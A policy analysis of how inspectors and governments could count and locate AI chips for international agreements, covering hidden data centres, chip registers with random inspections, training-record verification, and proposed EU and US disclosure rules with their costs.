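Inspectors would need a total accurate to within 0.5% to notice a single missing cluster of 100,000 H100e. One such cluster could matter a great deal, because it could perform about 6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 40% of its peak 8-bit speed, slightly more than in the largest training run that Epoch AI lists.

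Timing would cause errors even if every number were accurate. Companies sold about 12 million H100e in the first half of 2026, so 100,000 H100e is about a day and a half of sales. Inspectors would need to choose a date for the accounts and know where each undelivered chip was on that date.

Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's data for a rough calculation of this kind. They start with a total of 20.2 million and call the units chips, although their figures match Epoch AI's totals in H100e. Epoch AI assigned 15.7 million of these to named companies and 1.12 million to China, leaving 3.36 million for all other owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace many of those, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat this as an approximate upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

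The limit is less certain than it looks. Epoch AI infers who owns most Nvidia chips from revenue, so a chip can have a known owner without anyone having located it. Epoch AI had found the sites of only about 15% of the total. The remainder also depends on the total, and a 10% error in it would be twice as large as the million that Koopmanschap and Barten consider unaccounted for.

A sales total can rule out a hidden programme of 10 million H100e, but it cannot detect a hidden programme of any size. Even if the total reliably showed that hidden capacity was at most a million H100e, that would be enough for a programme several times larger than any known training run.

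### Finding a hidden data centre

Inspectors would need physical evidence to find undeclared chips. Such evidence gets weaker as sites get smaller, according to Koopmanschap and Barten:

| Size of site | Approximate power | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
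| 100 H100e | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

The main evidence for a limit near 10,000 H100e is a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found all the data centres above 10 megawatts in his sample and none of the four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that this is a single open study and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

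Electricity records have a similar weakness. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, few enough for inspectors to check one by one. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw that much power around the clock. If the threshold were 0.1 megawatts, the candidates would include millions of ordinary commercial buildings.

More efficient chips make the problem harder, because a site just too small for satellites to identify can hold more computing power with each new generation. For example, ten megawatts of GB200s provide about 75% more computing power than ten megawatts of H100s. Operators could also try to conceal sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

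### Registers, factory records and inspections

Inspectors can avoid much of this search by following chips from the factory. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that a consortium of governments monitor the factories, for example with continuous video of important machines. Fewer than two dozen factories could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023. Every company that handled a wafer, die or finished chip would be responsible for it until the next company received it. A directory would list each chip's serial number and final owner, who would have to report any resale or damage.

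Each type of record would correct a different weakness in the accounts:

| Record | What it adds | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Factory records | An exact count of new chips | Chips made before monitoring began |
| Custody records | The holder of each chip before installation | Theft on the way |
| Serial-number register | The owner of each chip | False declarations and secret resales |
| Random inspections | Evidence that the register is accurate | Chips that were never in the register |
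| Proof of destruction | Evidence that a missing chip no longer works | Chips lost without a trace |

Factory records would improve the accounts most, because they show how many working chips each factory ships. A secret factory is not a serious worry for now, because plants that make advanced chips are too large and complex to build unnoticed.

Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a register of chip locations and six would track production, but only three would inspect the factories. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes locating AI chips its first goal and then considers what the chips are doing.

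Inspectors would not have to see every registered chip. If a share *q* of a company's chips is missing, the chance that *n* random checks reveal at least one missing chip is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If a company with 100,000 chips has secretly resold 1,000, inspectors would need about 230 checks for a 90% chance of discovering it. They would need the same number for a company with a million chips that has resold 10,000, but about 2,300 if it has resold only 1,000.

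In the check Shavit describes, an inspector asks for a chip with a particular serial number, confirms that the owner still has it and looks for signs of tampering. Owners who don't want inspectors in their data centres could send the selected chips to a neutral site. If an owner reported the loss or destruction of a large number of chips, the consortium would investigate.

The greatest difficulty is the chips companies have already sold. When Shavit wrote, there were hundreds of thousands of them, and governments could not necessarily find them all. By the end of 2025, there were about 20 million. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing chips to enter the system through declarations when countries join an agreement. If a register of new chips had started in mid-2026, the older chips would still make up 25–30% of the world's computing power at the end of 2027, assuming none had been taken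 out of use.

Open sales data could be most useful when countries declare the chips they already have, because no one was monitoring the factories when those chips were made. If all countries together declared 12 million H100e against estimated sales of 20 million, neither a 10% error nor retired chips could explain the gap. The comparison works only for the world as a whole. If a large country stayed out of the agreement, its chips would add to the number unaccounted for.

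Political problems could still prevent a workable system. Koopmanschap and Barten do not consider how the United States and China would verify each other's enforcement, or what would happen after inspectors found a violation. They also leave out legal and commercial obstacles, which may stop an agreement before its technical limits matter.

### Do chips still matter if algorithms improve?

Researchers who favour monitoring chips acknowledge that the link between chips and risk may weaken, because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given capability. If that requirement halved every year, a dangerous model that now takes 100,000 H100s would take 10,000 in a little over three years and 1,000 in less than seven. Inspectors would have little chance of finding a cluster of 1,000 chips, though they might find one of 100,000.

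Shavit replies that the most advanced models will probably still need many chips, and that society most needs time to adapt to their new capabilities. This is a good argument for monitoring the largest developers, but a much weaker one for an agreement that tries to prevent a particular capability permanently, because the number of chips needed for that capability would keep falling. Such an agreement would have to lower its threshold repeatedly, and each reduction would cover more sites and cost more to enforce.

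Distributed training is another problem. If developers learn to train large models over slow connections, they could divide the work among many small sites. Satellites would probably miss a hundred hidden sites with 1,000 H100e each, which together would have as much computing power as one large cluster. Dividing the work would not hide registered chips, because inspectors would monitor each one wherever it was.

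Developers might also use consumer graphics cards, which neither Shavit nor Koopmanschap and Barten try to monitor. Shavit considers it ethically unacceptable to police people's personal computers. Inspectors could therefore expect to detect only training runs too large to carry out on these unmonitored cards.

### Can inspectors see what the chips are doing?

A complete register would still say nothing about how companies use their chips. Shavit notes that training a useful model and training a harmful one can require the same hardware and differ only in the code and data. He therefore proposes to combine the register with records of training:

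1. At random times, software built into each chip saves a copy of the part of the model in its memory, along with a digital fingerprint that the owner cannot change.
2. The developer keeps a record of the training data, settings and intermediate versions of each model.
3. Inspectors select chips at random and ask for the training record that matches each fingerprint.
4. A computer that both sides trust repeats parts of the training to check that the record is genuine, without showing the inspectors the data.

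Catching a forbidden training run then requires finding one of the chips that took part. Shavit calculates the number of checks needed for a limit of 10²⁵ operations and a world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. A developer could complete a run of that size in a year on about 105 chips. To have a 90% chance of catching it within a month of its end, inspectors would need to make about 232,000 checks a year. At 1,000 checks each, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 at the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021.

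With 20 million chips of the same speed, inspectors would need twice as many checks. Raising the limit to 5 × 10²⁶ operations would reduce that number to about 9,200 a year. At either limit, the method reliably catches only runs that reach at least twice the limit.

Shavit presents this as a design with unsolved problems. Nobody has a reliable way to recognise a forged training record. A skilled attacker with physical access can defeat a chip's security features, although an inspector might notice the damage. Scientists also use AI chips for other work, such as climate modelling, which the software cannot easily tell apart from training, so some chips would have to be exempt until it can.

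*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of verification so that inspectors need not rely on a single method. Some use features of the chips themselves, others use outside equipment such as network taps and power sensors, and others rely on people, including whistleblowers. Koopmanschap and Barten add a simpler fallback for when inspectors cannot establish what a group of chips is doing, in which the operator switches the chips off and the inspectors keep checking that they stay off. This would be reliable for declared chips, but it would also stop any useful work they were doing.

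None of these measures can undo completed training. Once a model exists, people can copy it without leaving a trace and run it on hardware outside the register. Inspectors would therefore have to catch a forbidden run before it finished. Shavit suggests they could do this by setting their detection threshold at a fraction of the legal limit and checking chips continuously, but a lower threshold requires proportionally more checks.

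## Which disclosures could governments require, and what would they cost?

In December 2026, neither American nor EU law required companies to publish how many AI chips they sell, own or run. Governments have concentrated on electricity and, more recently, on the location of exported chips. Rules on these subjects would reduce some of the uncertainty in open estimates, but they would not cover how many chips of each model a designer has delivered, which is the figure behind several of the largest errors so far.

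### What companies disclose now

American securities law requires listed companies to publish audited revenue and to report large write-offs and business dealings with their directors. It does not require them to publish unit sales. Researchers have estimated chip numbers from all three kinds of disclosure, including Nvidia's revenue, its write-off of H20s and Meta's payments to Broadcom. Epoch AI also notes an $800 million charge that AMD took when export controls blocked its MI308 chip, and a $361 million write-off at Intel related to its Gaudi AI chips.

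Most other information is voluntary, and companies differ greatly in what they offer:

| Company | In its accounts | Volunteered | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Revenue from computing products | Round totals for two generations | Yearly number of each model |
| AMD | Data-centre revenue, including ordinary processors | More than $5 billion from AI chips in 2024 | Chip numbers, and AI revenue in most quarters |
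| Amazon | Cloud revenue | More than 1.4 million Trainium2s | Numbers of its other AI chips |
| Google | Total capital spending | No TPU numbers | Number and mix of TPUs |
| Broadcom | Semiconductor revenue | AI revenue and the rough share from custom chips | Revenue and chips per customer |
| Cambricon | Units made and sold, all products together | – | Number of data-centre chips |

Cambricon is the exception because Chinese rules require listed manufacturers to report production and sales volumes. Publishing these numbers did not stop its revenue from growing more than fivefold in 2025. This is only modest evidence about how disclosure would affect Nvidia or AMD, because export controls had removed much of Cambricon's foreign competition.

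Companies tend to volunteer numbers when the news is good. In late 2024 Intel forecast that it would sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips the following year, but it appears not to have reported Gaudi revenue separately since then. Volunteered figures can also be too vague to use. In March 2026 Meta said it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own MTIA chips, without saying which versions. Most were probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's computing power.

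Epoch AI leaves Intel, Meta and several other chip designers out of its sales data and thinks they account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. It says its research on most of them is limited, so a reporting rule would be useful even if it only confirmed that guess.

### What developers disclose about their models

AI developers publish even less about the hardware they use. In early May 2026, Hugging Face examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform. Its software searched each model's description page, research paper and code for signs of particular chips, such as references to Nvidia's CUDA programming tools, and passed unclear cases to a language model. Of the 3,876 models in the results, it found signs of Nvidia chips for 1,581 and no usable sign of any chip for more than 40%.

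The method can err in both directions. Code that uses CUDA can run on Nvidia chips, but that does not prove the developer trained the model on them. The search also missed some chips, including those of Cerebras and SambaNova, and some information that developers published only in Chinese. The most-downloaded models did not necessarily use the most computing power. The problem also extends to closed models, since Epoch AI's database lists training hardware for only 38% of its notable ones.

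Energy disclosure has become less common. In *Misinformation by Omission*, Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025) sorted 754 notable models released between 2010 and early 2025 by what their developers disclosed. Some developers reported energy use or emissions directly, some released the model's weights or enough information about its training for outsiders to make an estimate, and the rest did neither. Direct reporting peaked in 2022, at 10% of that year's models. By the first quarter of 2025, most new models had no disclosure of either kind.

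Luccioni and colleagues also looked at the 20 most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, in May 2025. Models with no disclosure handled 84% of the tokens, and the single model with direct disclosure handled 2%. OpenRouter serves only a small part of the market, so these percentages may not hold for AI use in general. The study also counts developers as having disclosed energy directly if they multiplied a chip's TDP by its hours of use, although this calculation can be quite inaccurate.

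### Electricity reporting in Europe

The EU made data-centre reporting compulsory in 2024, about two years before the United States began planning a mandatory survey (devtake, *The US government is about to make data centers show their power*). Operators must report each year on sites with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, enough power for about 345 H100s. The European Commission publishes totals and keeps the figures for individual sites confidential. The reports cover total electricity use but not average load.

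Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to document how much computation and time the training took, along with the model's known or estimated energy consumption. Regulators can request these documents, but developers do not have to publish them. Open-source models are exempt unless they are powerful enough to count as a "systemic risk".

Regulators could estimate the size of a training cluster from a run's total operations and duration. If a run took 5 × 10²⁶ operations and 90 days, the chips averaged about 6.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. At 40% of peak 8-bit speed, that would take about 81,000 H100s. This estimate covers only the chips used for that run, and the developer may have more.

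### Electricity reporting in the United States

The United States has no comparable national data. Even the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) takes its national total from Berkeley Lab's model. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, began to fill this gap with voluntary pilot surveys in March 2026. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies with data centres in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, and asked each to report on at least one site. In a letter published by Sen. Elizabeth Warren's office (2026), she and Sen. Josh Hawley urged the agency to make annual reporting mandatory. EIA (2026) replied that it needed the pilots to find out which questions produce good data and planned a mandatory survey afterwards.

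The agency proposed the national survey on 27 November, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). It would cover every data centre designed for at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment, enough for about 690 H100s. The agency expects 1,400 responses a year and would publish only aggregate statistics. The notice does not list the questions or confirm that answering would be compulsory. The public can comment until 26 January 2027, and the form then needs federal approval.

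The questions matter because total electricity use does not show how heavily AI chips are used. Suppose a site has 100 megawatts of AI equipment that uses 500 gigawatt-hours in a year. At full power it would have used 876 gigawatt-hours, so its average load was 57%, the figure energy researchers lack most. But if the survey recorded only a building's design capacity, a half-empty data centre would look like a full one with idle chips. If it did not separate AI equipment from ordinary servers, the result would average two very different loads.

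Electricity companies could supply totals more cheaply, because they already meter their customers, but they usually report sales only by broad category, such as residential or commercial. Grist's *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring* illustrates what meter data can add to outside estimates. Researchers led by a Harvard team identified 403 very large American data centres and estimated from their power capacity that they used 82 TWh a year. In Virginia, the sites they found accounted for about 15% of electricity sales. Dominion Energy, the state's largest electricity seller, said data centres made up 28% of its own sales there. The gap is partly because the two figures cover different areas and sizes of data centre, but the researchers' list clearly left out many sites.

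Congress passed a bill on 1 December that would require the EIA to include computing sites in its regular survey of electricity companies, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. The same report says that federal regulators have approved a register of customers that draw more than 50 megawatts. At a peak PUE of 1.4, a 50-megawatt site could hold about 25,000 H100s, or GB200s equivalent to about 43,000 H100s. Neither measure would fully capture the electricity that data centres generate on site, which is why the EIA included on-site generation in its pilots.

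A separate bill, the AI Environmental Impacts Act, would make more of the data public. AI data centres above 50 megawatts would report to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, and the agency would publish everything they report except confidential commercial information. A 2024 version would have left reporting voluntary (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory*, 2026). The new bill went to committee in June. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

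### Tracking exported chips

The Chip Security Act is closer to becoming law. It would require chipmakers to verify where exported AI chips are and to notify the government if they suspect chips have been diverted. Eastland reported in early December (*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*) that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

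The version that a House committee approved in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to choose a method. The options include on-site audits and "pings", in which a chip answers a signal from a computer at a known location. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. Pings from Kuala Lumpur could therefore confirm that a chip was not in Shanghai, more than 3,000 kilometres away, but could not easily show whether it was in Malaysia or neighbouring Singapore. A smuggler could keep the chip offline, but that would give inspectors a reason to look for it.

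The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia's actions are better evidence. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that Nvidia has announced that certain cloud companies outside the United States must use its location-tracking technology.

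The effect of audits on smuggling estimates would depend on how the audits were done. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be random, so a company could move chips before the inspectors arrive. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound, and it applies to statistics as well as enforcement. If inspectors looked for 1,000 randomly chosen chips and could not find 30 of them, the missing share would probably be between 2% and 4%, or 40,000 to 80,000 chips if 2 million had been exported. The top of that range is twice the bottom, while the top of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips is more than five times the bottom.

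Random checks would still not cover chips exported before the law took effect, chips that smugglers bought inside the United States and never declared, or chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the Commerce Department authority to regulate those rentals.

The main measures would supply these missing numbers:

| Measure | Who would see the data | Status in December 2026 | Missing number |
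|---|---|---|---|
| EU data-centre reporting | Public, as totals | In force | Electricity |
| EU AI Act | Regulators, on request | In force | Energy and computation per model |
| EIA survey | Public, as totals | Proposed for 2027 | Electricity, possibly load |
| AI Environmental Impacts Act | Public, with exceptions | In committee | Electricity of large AI sites |
| Chip Security Act | Chipmakers and government | Agreed for the defence bill | Location of exported chips |

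None of them would give the number of chips sold or a public breakdown of who owns them.

### Costs and objections

Filling in the forms would cost companies little. The EIA estimates that its survey would take them 12,200 hours a year in total and cost them about $1.16 million, or roughly $830 per response. By comparison, even the smallest site in the survey could hold almost $20 million worth of H100s. The estimate covers reporting and record-keeping, but some operators might also need new meters to separate AI equipment from other servers.

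Longer surveys provoke more resistance. In 2026 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, sent more than 250 questions to 461 existing or planned data-centre projects of at least 25 megawatts. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026) quotes an energy researcher, Ed Hirs, who called the survey "very, very intrusive". He accepted the questions about energy and water but thought the ones about finances and ownership went beyond what ERCOT needed.

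Trade secrets are a more serious concern. If Nvidia published unit sales and revenue for each chip model, customers could calculate its average price and use it to negotiate. Unit sales alone would reveal much less, because Nvidia reports one revenue figure for all its computing products. Its chief executive has volunteered both the number of Hoppers sold and the revenue from them, so Nvidia does not keep even this information secret once a generation is ageing. Google's suppliers have more to lose, because Broadcom designs TPUs mainly for one customer, and anyone who knew the number of TPUs could estimate their price fairly closely.

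Disclosure would also help rivals judge each other's capacity, though it would help outsiders more. The large developers already study their competitors, as OpenAI did when it estimated Anthropic's power capacity in a memo to investors, and they can buy analysts' research that the public cannot see.

Luccioni and colleagues answer the competition argument by noting that food companies compete even though they print their ingredients on the packet. This comparison supports limited disclosure better than full disclosure, because a list of ingredients does not include the recipe.

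Publishing the exact locations of chips could help thieves, saboteurs and smugglers. A public register that linked serial numbers to buildings would be particularly risky, since it would show where to find valuable chips. National totals don't carry this risk. Secrecy gives the largest sites only limited protection, because anyone can find them in satellite images.

Finally, an official number can seem more precise than it is. If a law did not define what to count, ambiguous totals like those from Nvidia and Amazon would gain authority without becoming clearer.

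Secrecy leads to false precision too. The widely repeated claim that one ChatGPT query uses 3 watt-hours combines a remark by the chairman of Google's parent company, who had no role at OpenAI, with a 2009 figure for Google searches. Luccioni and colleagues checked 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy use and found that 53 repeated this figure or the related claim that a query uses ten times as much energy as a search. *Information is Power* (2026), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, gives a range of 0.24 to 3 watt-hours across studies. It argues for mandatory, detailed electricity reporting because grid operators without good data have to plan for the worst case, and customers pay for the extra capacity.

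### Delayed, aggregated and confidential reporting

Statistical agencies have long collected sensitive information from companies and published only totals. EIA (2026), for example, proposes to survey the energy use of American factories every year. A new data-centre survey would come under a 2018 law that keeps individual answers confidential.

An audit in Texas suggests that confidentiality matters to data-centre companies. ERCOT promised to keep individual answers private, and 95% of the projects in the audit responded. It later asked for permission to publish each project's answers. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that only six projects had said they were willing by 3 December. ERCOT thought the companies might be worried about revealing their exact locations, so it offered to publish the county instead of GPS coordinates.

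The response rate was high partly because of confidentiality and partly because the governor had paused approvals of new large projects until the audit was finished, which gave developers a strong incentive to answer. They had failed to respond to earlier state surveys about water use. The six volunteers are a poor basis for statistics, since companies with low water use or quiet sites have more reason to agree. A voluntary public database could therefore easily make the industry look better than it is.

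Publishing only a national total works better for electricity than for chips, because an electricity total combines hundreds of sites. Statistical agencies usually withhold a total if one company could subtract its own figure and closely estimate a competitor's. Nvidia supplied about 66% of the computing power sold by the end of 2025, and Google about 18%. If a government published only the total, Google could subtract its TPUs and get a figure about 24% higher than Nvidia's true one. Epoch AI's estimate was within about 7% of Nvidia's own totals, so a combined figure would reveal little about Nvidia that its accounts do not. It would not help researchers much, though, because they need to know how many chips of each model exist. Each model comes from a single designer, so those counts cannot be combined across companies.

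Delaying publication is more useful for chip numbers. Last year's sales figures are less useful than current ones to a customer negotiating this year's price, but they remain valuable to researchers. If researchers knew the exact stock of a year ago and knew only that it had since grown between 2.1-fold and 2.6-fold, they could estimate the current stock to within about 11%. Delayed figures would also let them catch a large mistake, such as the one for Trainium2, before it affected many years of data.

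Fully confidential reports help a regulator, but everyone else must still rely on the old estimates. As a compromise, governments could let approved researchers work with individual answers under security rules. The EIA has begun seeking approval for a form covering the data-security requirements for such access (EIA, 2026).

### The least disclosure that would help

Four numbers would correct most of the large errors and gaps in the open estimates:

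1. **Chips delivered.** Designers that deliver more than 100,000 H100e in a year would publish the number of chips of each model, six months after the year ends. A chip would mean one finished package, however many dies it contains, and it would count on the day the designer delivers it.
2. **Average load.** Operators with at least 1 megawatt of AI equipment would report the equipment's rated power and its electricity use over the year. The government would publish national totals.
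3. **Missing exports.** Inspectors would look for a random sample of exported chips each year, and the government would publish the share they could not find.
4. **Rentals to Chinese companies.** Large cloud companies would report how much computing power they rent to customers based in China, and the government would publish one total.

The most important disclosure is how many chips of each model were delivered. It would have prevented the overestimate of Trainium2s, explained the gap for Blackwells and shown which TPUs Google bought. Researchers could then use published specifications to calculate the chips' computing power, memory or maximum electricity use. The threshold is about 1% of the computing power sold in 2025, so small designers would be exempt.

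Average load is the largest source of uncertainty in the electricity estimates. The EIA could collect data on it by adding two questions to its proposed form, although the answers would cover only the United States.

Governments could require cloud companies to report how much computing capacity they rent to Chinese customers each year. The largest American ones declined to give ChinaTalk this figure, which is one reason its estimate is so uncertain. Under the November export rule, suppliers already need to know whether a data centre serves many Chinese customers, so reporting a yearly total should take little extra work.

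Companies would not have to publish prices, customers' names, exact locations or quarterly figures. Researchers could correct the main errors without these details, which are the ones that rivals and thieves could use most easily.

No American or European rule could fill the gap in data on Huawei. China's disclosure rules for listed companies do not apply either, because Huawei is not listed on a stock exchange.
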